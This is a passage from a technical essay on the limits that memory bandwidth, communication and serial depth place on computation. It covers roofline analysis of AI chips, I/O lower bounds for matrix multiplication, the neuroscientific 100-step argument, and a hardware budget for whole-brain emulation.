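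Multiplying a matrix by a vector has an intensity far below the corner. The program multiplies each weight by one entry of the vector and adds the result to a running sum, which is two FLOP per two-byte weight, or 1 FLOP per byte. With a batch of b vectors, the chip can read each weight once and use it b times, so the intensity is about b FLOP per byte.

| Vectors in the batch | FLOP per byte | Attainable speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak |
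|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 0.55% |
| 8 | 8 | 176 | 4.4% |
| 64 | 64 | 1,408 | 35% |
| 182 | 182 | 4,000 | 100% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,000 | 100% |

Up to the corner, a bigger batch takes no more time. A square matrix with 8,192 rows occupies 134 megabytes, and reading it takes about 6 microseconds whether the chip multiplies it by one vector or by 182. The vectors add some traffic, which moves the corner for this matrix to a batch of about 190.

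With smaller, one-byte weights, Rubin's peak rises to 17,500 trillion FLOP/s, and the intensity is 2b because each byte read is a whole weight. A single vector runs twice as fast as before, at 44 trillion FLOP/s, but uses only 0.25% of the new peak. The chip needs a batch of nearly 400 to reach this peak.

Gholami, Yao and colleagues measured the effect on an Intel processor in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024). They compared BERT-Base, which processes all the tokens of a text at once, with GPT-2, which produces them one at a time. The two models are almost the same size and need similar numbers of FLOP. GPT-2 took much longer at every text length because it multiplies matrices by single vectors, while BERT multiplies matrices by matrices. GPT-2 was also slower than BERT-Large, which needs more FLOP. They ran one text at a time and note the result may not hold for large batches.

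The roofline model gives an upper limit. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran point out that rooflines oversimplify bottlenecks and miss how memory behaves as a program runs. In their tests, the B200's matrix units reached about 96% of their theoretical peak when the multiplications were independent, and they conclude that memory bandwidth and the overhead of starting each program limit the chip's performance. The conclusion is plausible, but another table in the same paper gives only a quarter of that speed for one two-byte format.

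Advertised peaks can also be too high for this formula. NVIDIA's table for a system of eight B200s works out to 4,500 trillion FLOP/s per chip on two-byte numbers, twice what Lockwood lists for ordinary matrices. The higher figure applies only if half the weights are zeros in a pattern that lets the chip skip them.

### The least data a matrix multiplication can move

Multiplying two large matrices reuses each number far more than multiplying a matrix by a vector does. Two n-by-n matrices contain 2n² numbers, and the usual method does n³ multiply-adds (each counts as two FLOP). If everything fit in fast memory, the chip would have to read each number only once, but usually it doesn't fit, so the chip has to read some again.

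Hong and Kung proved in 1981 that this extra traffic has a lower limit. *Minimizing Communication in Linear Algebra* (Ballard, Demmel and colleagues, 2009) explains that a machine whose fast memory holds M numbers must move an amount of data proportional to at least n³/√M between fast and slow memory. Irony, Toledo and Tiskin gave a new proof in 2004 and extended the result to parallel machines. Smith, Lowery and colleagues later found the exact constant in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (2017), which makes the limit about 2n³/√M for large matrices.

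Their proof is geometric. Each multiply-add uses one number from each input matrix and updates one number in the result, so it corresponds to a unit cube whose coordinates are a row, a column and a position in the sum. Any set of multiply-adds forms a solid, and the numbers it uses from the three matrices correspond to the solid's shadows along the three axes. Loomis and Whitney had already proved that a solid's volume is at most the square root of the product of its three shadow areas.

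A stretch of the program that reads R numbers can use those and the M already in fast memory, or M + R in total. The volume is largest when the three shadows are equal, so the stretch can contain at most ((M + R)/3)^(3/2) multiply-adds. Setting R = 2M gives the tightest bound, M^(3/2) multiply-adds for 2M reads. Apart from a small correction at the ends, no program can therefore average more than √M/2 multiply-adds per number read.

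A simple method comes close to this. The program keeps a square block of the result in fast memory, about √M numbers on each side. It reads √M numbers from a column of one matrix and √M from a row of the other, multiplies every pair, and adds the M products to the block. It therefore does M multiply-adds for every 2√M reads.

Because of the square root, a machine needs four times as much fast memory to halve the traffic, but the amount can still be small. To reach 182 FLOP per byte with two-byte numbers, Rubin needs 182 multiply-adds per number, so M must be at least 364², or about 132,000 numbers, which take up a quarter of a megabyte. If the arithmetic units became twice as fast and memory bandwidth stayed the same, the chip would need a megabyte. Real chips divide their fast memory among many blocks and several levels, and Ballard and colleagues note that the limit applies separately between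 each pair of neighboring levels.

Fast memory helps much less when multiplying a matrix by a vector. Each weight is used only once, so any method must read every weight. More fast memory helps only if it can hold a substantial part of the matrix from one multiplication to the next.

Methods that need fewer multiplications also have a minimum amount of data they must move. Ballard et al. (2011), in *Graph Expansion and Communication Costs of Fast Matrix Multiplication*, derived this minimum for Strassen's method, which takes about n^2.81 multiplications. Strassen's method moves less data than the usual method but benefits slightly less from extra memory, since quadrupling the memory cuts the minimum traffic by a factor of about 1.75.

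On a cluster, data movement also limits strong scaling, the speedup from adding processors to a problem of fixed size. *Tight Memory-Independent Parallel Matrix Multiplication Communication Lower Bounds* (Al Daas, Ballard and colleagues, 2022) proves that if P processors share the multiplication of two n-by-n matrices equally, each needs access to at least 3n²/P^(2/3) numbers, even if its own memory is unlimited. With eight times as many processors, each does an eighth as much arithmetic but still needs a quarter as much data.

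One Rubin chip at peak speed multiplies two 65,536 × 65,536 matrices in 141 milliseconds. Spread over 512 chips, the arithmetic takes 0.28 milliseconds. But each chip needs at least 200 million numbers, and if the matrices start out evenly divided, it has only an eighth of them. The other numbers, 350 megabytes in total, take about 1.8 milliseconds to arrive over the network. The 512 chips are therefore at most 80 times as fast as one, although nearly all the operations are independent. NVLink could deliver the data in 0.2 milliseconds, but it connects only 72 chips.

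### Messages, shared links and distance

Those transfer times count only bandwidth. Sending a message also involves a fixed delay, however short the message is, and Ballard and colleagues use a standard model that adds the two:

time = latency + size/bandwidth

Suppose the latency is 5 microseconds and the bandwidth is 0.2 TB/s. A message of one kilobyte takes 5.005 microseconds, nearly all of it latency. At one megabyte, latency and transfer each take 5 microseconds, and at one gigabyte the latency is only a thousandth of the total. Programmers therefore try to combine many small messages into a few large ones, which is possible only when the data is ready at the same time. If each message depends on the reply to the one before, the program has to wait the full latency every time.

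In the model, messages don't delay each other, and Al Daas and colleagues likewise assume a separate link between every pair of processors. A cluster of thousands of chips can't have that many cables, so messages share links. Engineers describe the capacity of such a network by its bisection bandwidth, which is the smallest total bandwidth of the links that must be cut to divide the machine into two equal halves.

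A chip can send one gigabyte in 5 milliseconds over a link that carries 0.2 TB/s in each direction. If 1,024 chips each send a gigabyte to a randomly chosen partner, about half the messages have to cross the middle of the machine, which means 256 gigabytes each way. If the chips form a 32-by-32 grid with links between neighbors, 32 links cross the middle and the exchange takes at least 40 milliseconds. In a ring, only two links cross it, and the exchange takes at least 640 milliseconds. A network with 512 links across the middle would not slow the chips, but it needs many more switches and cables.

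Larger grids do worse because a grid with four times as many chips sends four times as much traffic across its middle but has only twice as many links there. Stacking the chips in three dimensions helps, but the number of links across the middle still grows more slowly than the number of chips. Programs that mostly exchange data between neighboring chips avoid this problem, which is one reason locality matters so much in the design of parallel algorithms.

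Better links can raise bandwidth, but the speed of light sets a minimum latency. Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers per second, so it takes half a microsecond to cross a 100-meter hall and 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometers. In one cycle of a 1.7 GHz clock, it travels about 12 centimeters.

Communication delay matters most for computations with long serial chains. The deep computation in the earlier example has 10^12 steps in a row and takes nearly 17 minutes if each step takes a nanosecond. If each step needed a result from a machine 100 meters away, light delay alone would make it take almost six days. The shallow computation, with 1,000 steps, would take half a millisecond longer.

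### Has memory kept up with arithmetic?

In 1995, Wulf and McKee predicted that processors would hit a "memory wall". In Gholami and colleagues' retelling of the argument, a processor does one operation per cycle and finds 80% of its data in fast memory. If each fetch from main memory takes more than five cycles, main memory limits the processor's speed, and faster arithmetic makes no difference.

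*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that peak FLOP/s has grown about 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. The report gives these rates for 30 years, but they come from Gholami and colleagues, who give them for 20 years. Over those 20 years, peak FLOP/s grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold. Memory capacity has also lagged. By Zanichelli and colleagues' comparison, the El Capitan supercomputer has 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

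At those rates, the number of FLOP a chip must do per byte to stay busy nearly doubles every two years. By the square-root rule above, fast memory would have to grow about 3.5 times in the same period for matrix multiplication to keep the chip busy.

Part of the gap comes from smaller number formats. Gholami and colleagues say that switching from four-byte to two-byte numbers raised hardware speed more than tenfold. The switch also let the same bandwidth carry twice as many numbers, a gain that doesn't show up when bandwidth is measured in bytes.

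Recent chips only partly follow the trend. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the specifications of Google's AI chips, and The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* compares Ironwood's links with those of the TPU v5p, released about two years earlier. Google's *Ironwood* compares the chip with Trillium, a smaller chip released between the two. SemiAnalysis compares NVIDIA's Rubin with the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

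| Change | Two-byte FLOP/s | One-byte FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth | Links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, per two years | 3.0× (peak, formats vary) | | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| TPU v5p to Ironwood | 5.0× | 10× | 2.7× | 1.1× |
| Trillium to Ironwood | 2.5× | 5.0× | 4.5× | 1.5× |
| Blackwell to Rubin | 1.6× | 3.5× | 2.8× | 2.0× |

Memory bandwidth grew faster than the long-run trend in all three cases. From Blackwell to Rubin it outpaced two-byte arithmetic, so the corner of the roofline fell from about 281 to 182 FLOP per byte. With one-byte numbers, the corner rose from about 560 to 800. Google's choice of Trillium as the baseline makes Ironwood's memory look better, since Trillium had unusually little bandwidth for its arithmetic. From the v5p to Ironwood, the corner nearly doubled, from 166 to 313.

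The links are still the clearest weakness, especially in Google's chips. These few chips from two companies don't establish a new trend, but they do suggest that designers can add memory bandwidth when customers need it. A forecast that extends the old rates for another decade may be too pessimistic about memory.

### Putting memory next to the arithmetic

Designers can shorten the path between memory and processor in several ways, the oldest of which is caching. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) considers it essential to stack memory and processors in three dimensions, with the fastest memory closest to the arithmetic and slower, cheaper memory behind it. Gholami and colleagues suggest giving up some peak FLOP/s to make room for better caches and more memory.

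Software can also save memory by doing more arithmetic, as Izhikevich's brain simulation did. A program training a neural network can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Gholami and colleagues report that this can reduce memory use by up to a factor of five with 20% more computation.

A more radical option is to keep all the data on the processor. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists the Groq 3, a chip for running AI models, alongside Rubin in the same NVIDIA system. The Groq 3 has about 500 megabytes of on-chip memory, with a bandwidth of about 80 TB/s according to Hashrate Index. It can read its entire memory in about 6 microseconds, while Rubin needs 13 milliseconds to read its 288 gigabytes. But a model with 70 billion two-byte parameters, which fits on one Rubin, would need 280 Groq chips. Data then has to travel between the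 chips, and the links may become the bottleneck.

Wafer-scale processors reduce that problem by putting many more cores on one piece of silicon. Manufacturers normally cut a wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras makes a single processor from nearly the whole wafer and gives each core its own memory. Neighboring cores can exchange data over short on-chip wires. If a model is too big for the wafer's memory, the processor still has to bring in data from outside.

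Some designs do the arithmetic inside the memory. In one version, each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. A voltage on each row represents an entry of the vector, and the current through each cell is the product of that voltage and the cell's conductance. The currents in a column add up on a shared wire, so the array multiplies a matrix by a vector without reading out any weights. Precision is limited because analog currents are noisy and the results must be converted back to digital form. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) reports that companies already offer in-memory computing devices for running AI models.

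Neuromorphic chips copy this arrangement from the brain, storing the weights of artificial synapses next to the circuits that use them. They do work mainly when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues describe IBM's TrueNorth of 2014, with a million neurons and 256 million synapses per chip, and Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 system with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, far fewer than the 10,000 in Tegmark's estimate for the brain, so its neuron count is a poor guide to how much traffic it could handle. Working only on spikes can greatly reduce both computation and communication when few neurons fire. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that in large, densely connected networks that fire often, the overhead of managing the spikes may cancel the savings.

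## How many serial steps the brain takes

We can't count the steps on the brain's longest dependency chain because nobody has a program for the brain, but timing limits how many serial steps a quick reaction can involve. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so if a person sees something and reacts within a few hundred milliseconds, the signal can have passed through only about a hundred neurons in a row.

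### The 100-step argument

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used this argument in the early 1980s to support connectionism, which models the mind as a network of many simple units working at once. *Four Frames Suffice* (Feldman, 1982) points out that entire complex behaviors have to fit into about a hundred time steps, while the AI programs of the time needed millions.

The comparison is a little unfair to the programs, because it sets the brain's depth of a hundred steps against their total work. The programs took millions of steps on computers that mostly did one operation at a time, and their depth may have been much smaller. But the argument does rule out neurons carrying out such a program one operation at a time.

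Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, calls this the "100-step rule" for simple behaviors and applies it to memory. A conventional computer keeps its program and data in a passive memory, and a processor fetches and executes the instructions one after another. A brain that worked like this would be too slow by many orders of magnitude. He concludes that the brain has to encode its knowledge quite directly in its connections.

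### How long a step takes

The maximum number of serial steps is the time available divided by the time per step. If a reaction takes 300 milliseconds and each step takes 3 milliseconds, the brain can take at most 100 steps in a row. Neither time is exact, and the limit changes a lot with either.

| Time per step | Steps in 150 ms | Steps in 300 ms | Steps in 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 50 | 100 | 333 |
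| 5 ms | 30 | 60 | 200 |
| 10 ms | 15 | 30 | 100 |
| 50 ms | 3 | 6 | 20 |

Other connectionists also arrived at a hundred steps, but for tasks that take about a second, which implies 10 milliseconds per step. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay that compares the brain with physical limits on computers, uses the same figure for the time a group of neurons needs to add up a few spikes and send the result to the next group.

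The right figure depends mostly on how much information a neuron has to pass on at each step. The vision scientist David Marr assumed that a neuron represents a quantity by how often it fires. The neuron would then need an interval long enough for one to ten spikes to convey a number to even one part in ten, and he put that interval at 50 milliseconds or more. His own method for matching the images from the two eyes took at least four rounds, or 200 milliseconds, which he concluded was too slow for the brain.

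Sejnowski (1987), in *Open Questions About Computation in Cerebral Cortex*, quotes Marr's calculation and replies that neurons may not have to send accurate numbers. If only the probability that a neuron fires within a short interval matters, a round can take as little as 3 to 5 milliseconds, the minimum gap between spikes. At that speed, 40 or more rounds fit in 200 milliseconds. A group of neurons can also represent a number within a few milliseconds by the fraction that fire, so the brain could use extra neurons to shorten each step.

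Two reasonable assumptions about what neurons transmit give step counts that differ by a factor of ten or more, so "about a hundred" is best read as between ten and a few hundred.

### Timing the recognition of a picture

Reaction times include the time it takes to move a finger, so they overstate how long the brain needs to recognize something. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, found a way to separate recognition time from movement time. They showed participants unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond only if a photograph contained an animal. Participants were right 94% of the time, and their median reaction time was 445 milliseconds.

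Electrodes on the scalp picked up a difference much earlier: about 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, the voltage over the front of the head became more negative on trials without an animal. Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the visual processing for this task takes less than 150 milliseconds. That leaves almost 300 milliseconds of the median reaction time for deciding and moving.

Later experiments linked the 150-millisecond difference to the viewer's decision rather than to physical differences between the pictures. This addresses the worry that the electrodes picked up only a difference in color or brightness between photographs of animals and other photographs.

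The light-sensitive cells in the eye are slow, so some of the 150 milliseconds passes before the cortex receives anything. Sejnowski puts this delay at 25 to 50 milliseconds. That leaves 100 to 125 milliseconds, enough for 10 to 12 steps of 10 milliseconds each, or 20 to 40 steps of 3 to 5 milliseconds. The signal has to pass through a series of visual areas, ending in the inferotemporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects. Thorpe and colleagues argued that the processing must therefore run essentially in one direction, with no time for signals to go back and forth. This follows if a step takes 10 milliseconds, but 3-millisecond steps would leave time for a few short loops.

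Practice doesn't appear to reduce the number of serial steps. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks. The participants categorized new photographs as fast as the ones they had practiced on, and the researchers took this as evidence for a number of stages "that cannot be compressed". That may be too strong a conclusion from one task, because the participants had been recognizing animals all their lives and may already have been as fast as practice could make them.

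Since the 1970s, psychologists have also shown people rapid streams of pictures, a method called rapid serial visual presentation. Viewers can understand the pictures even when they follow each other very quickly. But these experiments measure throughput better than latency, because early visual areas can start on the next picture while later areas are still working on the last one. A viewer who can follow ten pictures a second may still take 150 milliseconds to recognize each one, in which case dividing the 100 milliseconds per picture by the time per step would underestimate the number of serial steps.

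### Deliberation, loops and dendrites

The 100-step rule covers only quick tasks. An hour of thought has time for 360,000 serial steps of 10 milliseconds, or 1.2 million of 3 milliseconds. These are also upper limits, since someone who works on a problem for an hour may try many ideas that don't depend on one another. The experiments on pictures can't show how many serial steps a mathematical proof takes.

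A brain of fixed size can carry out long chains of serial steps because signals can travel around loops and reuse the same neurons. The number of brain areas between the eye and the hand is therefore a poor guide to the number of serial steps, since even a short route can support a long computation if the person takes more time.

Sejnowski describes a range of strategies, from getting an answer in a single pass through the network to relaxation, in which neurons exchange signals repeatedly until their activity settles into a stable pattern. He suggests that people may learn to recognize common objects in one pass and use relaxation for new or more complicated ones. Fabre-Thorpe and colleagues' finding that new photographs take no longer is only weak evidence against this, because a new picture of an animal isn't a new kind of object.

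The count also treats each neuron as a single step. Neurons receive most of their inputs on branches called dendrites. If dendrites contain channels that open and close with the voltage, as Sejnowski discusses, each branch, or even a patch of its membrane, can transform its inputs before they reach the rest of the cell. A neuron would then resemble a small network, whereas neuroscientists long thought of dendrites as fairly passive wires that add up signals. If a signal went through three such transformations in every neuron, a chain of a hundred neurons would contain three hundred operations in a row. The chain would take no longer, because each neuron's response time already includes whatever happens inside it.

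A digital machine needs extra serial steps to simulate even a neuron that only adds its inputs. Adding about 10,000 inputs in pairs takes 14 rounds, so a chain of a hundred neurons takes about 1,400 successive rounds. If each round took one cycle, a 1.7 GHz chip would finish in less than a microsecond, provided the data were already in place.

### A short chain with a lot of work at each step

How much work a brain does in a hundred steps depends on how many neurons are active and what each of them does. Tegmark's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s comes to 10^13 operations in a step of 10 milliseconds. Carlsmith finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, which comes to between 10^11 and 10^15 operations per step for the same number of serial steps.

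A step of 10 milliseconds is very long for a computer that has to keep up with the brain. With a network latency of 5 microseconds, machines could exchange 2,000 messages one after another in that time, though a simulator may have to advance time in much smaller steps. The million-processor machine from the earlier examples could also do 10^13 operations in exactly 10 milliseconds, if the operations are independent and every processor is always busy. So a chain of this length doesn't prevent a parallel machine from matching the brain's speed, but if each step takes 10^13 operations, this machine has no time left to wait for data.

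The brain can't add parallel work without limit either. Feldman points out that each eye sends about a million fibers to the brain. Giving every possible pair of points its own neuron to check for a line between them would take around 10^12 neurons, about ten times as many as the brain has. So even with only a hundred steps, the brain needs methods that don't require a detector for every possibility.

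*Brain Efficiency* goes further and concludes from the timing that the brain's circuits probably use close to the smallest possible number of steps, so no machine built on conventional hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same hardware. The evidence doesn't show this. If people can recognize an animal in a hundred steps, the task needs at most about a hundred serial steps, but another method might take ten. The essay also generalizes from vision, the best-understood case, to all thinking. And slow neurons kept evolution from using methods with thousands of steps for fast reactions, even any that would need far fewer operations.

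### Memory and connections in the brain

A short chain of serial steps would save little time if neurons had to wait for data. Sejnowski says that memory and processing share the same circuitry in the cortex. Feldman thought there was enough evidence to assume that long-term memories form through changes in the strength of connections. That strength is already stored at the synapse when a spike arrives, so the neuron doesn't have to fetch a weight from elsewhere.

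With 10,000 connections per neuron, a computer that fetches every weight from a separate memory has to move about 10,000 times as many numbers as the brain, which only has to send each neuron's output. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that reading 10^15 bits of weights over a distance of 3 centimeters would take almost 3 kilojoules. Doing so a hundred times a second would take almost 300 kilowatts. Critics have disputed the essay's figures for the energy lost in wires, but the ratio of 10,000 doesn't depend on them. The ratio does assume that the computer reads every weight at every step. If neurons fire once a second on average, only about 1% of them fire in any 10 milliseconds, and a program that could skip the rest would read far fewer weights.

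Batching would also reduce the traffic per input, but for a simulated brain it means running many copies together, each at the same speed as before. In an example from *Brain Efficiency*, a thousand graphics processors together have enough memory for one brain-sized network, but could do enough arithmetic to run about a thousand copies of it.

However, keeping memory in the synapses makes it hard for the brain to reuse one small set of weights across a whole picture, as a convolutional layer does. One part of the visual cortex can't use the synaptic strengths stored in another, so the brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field.

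Most neuron outputs travel only a short distance. *Making BREAD*, a paper on what AI could borrow from biology, describes a brain with dense connections between nearby neurons and few between distant ones. Two distant neurons in the cortex are very unlikely to be directly connected, but any two neurons are only a few links apart. If each neuron has 10,000 connections, signals from one could in principle reach all 10^11 others in three links, since 10,000 cubed is 10^12. If each neuron had only two outgoing connections, it would take at least 36 links. The real number is higher than three because many of a neuron's connections go to the same neighborhood, but a short chain of steps can still combine information from across the brain.

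The scarcity of long connections may limit what the brain can do with that information. Sejnowski gives the example of storing the combination of two facts represented by neurons in separate regions. If few axons (the fibers that carry a neuron's output) run directly between the regions, it is hard to see how the brain links the two facts, and nobody knew how when he wrote. The equivalent in a computer cluster would be low bandwidth between nodes.

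Signals also take time to travel. The fastest axons conduct them at up to 100 meters per second, so a spike can cross 10 centimeters in a millisecond. At 1 meter per second, the same trip would take a tenth of a second, which is most of the time that Thorpe and colleagues allow for recognizing a picture. As *Brain Efficiency* notes, the fastest spikes travel about as far in a millisecond as a computer's signals do in one clock cycle, so brains and computers face similar limits on distance relative to their own speeds.

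### The energy cost of communication

The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy, and some findings suggest that more of this energy goes to communication than to computation (*Towards principles of brain network organization and function*, 2024). Levy and Calvert (2021) calculated the ratio in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*.

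The preprint of *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that computation in the cortex uses about 0.1 watts and long-distance communication 3.5 watts, both in the form of ATP, the molecule that delivers energy within cells. These figures aren't directly comparable to the often-quoted 20 watts for the whole brain, which measures the glucose it takes in. Cells lose some energy turning glucose into ATP, and other brain regions and ordinary upkeep also need energy. An earlier draft put computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio of communication to computation at over 20, which gives some idea of how uncertain these estimates are.

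Levy and Calvert also used their energy accounts to predict how many synaptic transmissions it takes to make a neuron fire. Two calculations gave 2,500 and 2,000. The agreement gives the accounts some support but doesn't directly test the ratio of 35.

That ratio depends heavily on what counts as computation. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) used a different definition and attributed 99.998% of a neuron's energy use to communication, which makes the ratio about 50,000 to 1. A calculated energy budget for rodent gray matter, which contains most of the neurons' cell bodies and synapses, assigns 47% to spikes and 34% to their effects on the receiving neurons. If the spikes are communication and the effects are computation, the ratio is about 1.4 to 1. In all of these estimates communication uses more energy than computation, but they differ too much to support a particular ratio.

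The volume of the brain's wiring is a poor measure of the energy it uses. White matter, the bundles of insulated axons that connect distant regions, makes up about half the brain. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* treats its size as a sign of how much the brain devotes to communication, which is reasonable for space. But *Making BREAD* reports that white matter uses less energy than gray matter, because its axons have few of the channels that let ions cross the membrane.

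*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that a computer uses about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and about 64,000 times as much to fetch them from memory. The paper proposes giving the units of artificial networks active dendrites, so that each unit does more of the computation and the network uses less energy on communication.

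## A hardware budget for simulating a human brain

A computer has to advance a simulated brain in small time steps. With steps of one millisecond, a second of brain activity takes 1,000 steps in a row. Each step takes 14 rounds to add up a neuron's inputs in pairs, plus a few operations to work out whether the neuron fires. The longest chain of dependent operations for one second is therefore around 20,000 operations, which a 1.7 GHz chip could complete in about 12 microseconds if the data were already in place. If this chain were the only limit, a machine could run a brain tens of thousands of times faster than real time, but storing and moving the data makes the achievable speed much lower.

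### The roadmap's figures

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates what it would take to run a software model of a particular person's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom write that the task appears to be "strongly parallelizable", since neurons act at the same time and mostly affect nearby neurons.

The hardware requirements depend on how much biological detail the model needs. The roadmap covers eleven levels of detail, from whole brain regions down to quantum states. The two that matter most here, spiking networks and electrophysiological models, are in the middle of that range. A spiking network treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires. An electrophysiological model divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, which are short sections that each have their own voltage. State variables are the numbers, such as voltages, that the program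 must store and update.

| | Spiking network | Electrophysiology |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 10^15 compartments, 10 state variables each |
| Bytes | 8 per connection | 1 per state variable |
| Storage | 8,000 TB | 10,000 TB |
| Operations | 10 FLOP per "entity" | 1,000 FLOP per millisecond per compartment |
| Steps per second | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Processing | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP/s |

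The spiking network's processing figure of 10^18 FLOP/s doesn't follow from the entries above it. The product is 10^11 × 10 × 1,000 = 10^15 FLOP/s if the entities are neurons, or 10^19 if they are the 10^15 connections. Ten operations per millisecond is reasonable for a neuron, since the roadmap cites Izhikevich's estimates of 5 FLOP for the simplest spiking model and 13 for his own. To get 10^18, each connection would have to take one operation per step, which is the interpretation used in the rest of this section.

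The electrophysiology column has a similar problem. At 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, 10^15 compartments need 10^21 FLOP/s. The stated 10^22 is right only if each of the 10,000 steps per second takes 1,000 FLOP. An appendix to the roadmap repeats the calculation with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard description of how ion channels produce a spike. It uses 1,200 FLOP per compartment and gets 1.2×10^18 FLOP/s. But Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 FLOP is also per millisecond, so the total should be 1.2×10^21 FLOP/s.

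The same row of the appendix lists storage as 1.12×10^28 bits, but its own figures of 14 bytes for each of 10^15 compartments give 1.12×10^17 bits. Zanichelli and colleagues copied the larger number in 2025 as the top of the roadmap's storage range.

Sandberg and Bostrom present these as order-of-magnitude estimates, and they point out that a tenfold increase in complexity delays their forecasts by only about five years. A tenfold error is therefore tolerable when forecasting a date, but it still matters to someone buying the machine, who might need 10,000 chips instead of 1,000.

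Two of the inputs are also a little low. Four bytes can label only 4.3 billion neurons, so a program needs five bytes to point to any of 10^11, unless it uses shorter local addresses. One-millisecond steps may also be too coarse, because capturing spike timing requires a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds, according to the roadmap itself.

### Updating by the clock or by the spike

A simulator can advance time in two ways. A time-driven program updates the whole network at fixed time steps. An event-driven program keeps a queue of future events, such as spikes on their way to a synapse, and jumps to the next one. This is efficient only if the neuron model is simple enough for the program to calculate exactly what happens between spikes.

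Sandberg and Bostrom take their formulas for the cost of one second of brain time from a 2007 review of simulators by Brette and colleagues:

time-driven cost = cU × N/dt + cP × F × N × p

event-driven cost = (cU + cS + cQ) × F × N × p

N is the number of neurons, dt is the length of a step in seconds, F is the number of times a neuron fires per second, and p is the number of synapses per neuron. The computation required is cU to update a neuron, cP to deliver a spike to one synapse, and cQ to add an event to the queue and later remove it. The roadmap doesn't define cS, which is presumably the computation required to work out when the neuron will next fire.

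For a human brain with 10^11 neurons that each have 10,000 synapses and fire once a second, F × N × p is 10^15 spike deliveries per second. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the time-driven program also makes N/dt = 10^15 neuron updates per second. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the updates to account for most of the computation because each one takes more computation than a delivery. The event-driven program updates a neuron whenever a spike reaches it, which happens every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so it also makes 10^15 updates per second. They conclude that the two methods are about equally fast.

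That depends on the time step and the firing rate. With one-millisecond steps, the time-driven program makes a tenth as many neuron updates. If neurons fired once every ten seconds, the event-driven program would do a tenth as much work.

In both formulas, the program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. The 10^18 FLOP/s in the roadmap's table is instead based on an operation on every connection in every millisecond, though only one connection in a thousand has just received a spike. A program that updates neurons at every time step and synapses only when spikes arrive would need 10^15 FLOP/s for the neurons and, at 10 FLOP per spike delivered, another 10^16 for the synapses. The total is about 1/90 of 10^18.

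Whether a program can skip idle synapses depends on the model. If a synapse's state only decays between spikes, the program can calculate the decay when the next spike arrives. If the learning rule compares the timing of spikes on both sides of the synapse, the program must also read a neuron's incoming synapses each time that neuron fires, which roughly doubles the traffic. If the synapse responds continuously to calcium or to the local voltage, the program may have to update it at every step.

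### Counting the chips

Suppose the chip does 10^15 FLOP/s, holds 80 gigabytes and reads its memory at 3.35 TB/s, which are roughly the specifications of NVIDIA's H100, two generations older than Rubin. The table gives the number of chips needed to meet each of the spiking network's requirements separately, if the simulation has to run in real time.

| Requirement | H100-class chips | Rubin chips |
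|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 250 |
| 8,000 TB of storage | 100,000 | 28,000 |
| Reading only the synapses that spikes reach, at 1 Hz | 2,400 | 360 |
| Reading all state every millisecond | 2.4 million | 360,000 |

Both bandwidth rows assume 8 bytes per connection. At one spike per second, the machine reads each of the 10^15 connections once a second, which requires 8,000 TB/s. Reading every connection each millisecond requires a thousand times as much bandwidth.

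Only the last row goes with the 10^18 FLOP/s in the first, because a program that operates on every connection in every millisecond also has to read each one that often. On H100s, that program needs 1,000 chips for the arithmetic and 2.4 million for the memory traffic. It does one operation for every 8 bytes it reads, while the chip needs about 300 operations per byte to stay busy. A program that processes connections only when spikes arrive needs 11 chips for arithmetic and 2,400 for bandwidth. In both cases, an estimate based on operations alone would be too low by a factor of more than 200, even before counting storage.

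A count of 250 Rubin chips is too low even for the arithmetic, because it is based on the chip's peak speed for multiplying matrices, and updating scattered synapses isn't matrix multiplication. At the 130 trillion FLOP/s of Rubin's general arithmetic units, the arithmetic needs about 7,700 chips, still well below the 28,000 needed for storage. The H100's rated speed is also for matrix multiplication, so it too overstates how fast the chip could update synapses.

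A machine just large enough to store the network would have 100,000 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that xAI's Colossus cluster has that many. Each chip takes 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory, so a simulation that reads everything every millisecond would run 24 times slower than real time. A machine built from Rubin chips, which have more memory but also more bandwidth, would run 13 times slower than real time. If the program reads only the synapses that spikes reach, the 100,000 H100s use about 2.4% of their memory bandwidth.

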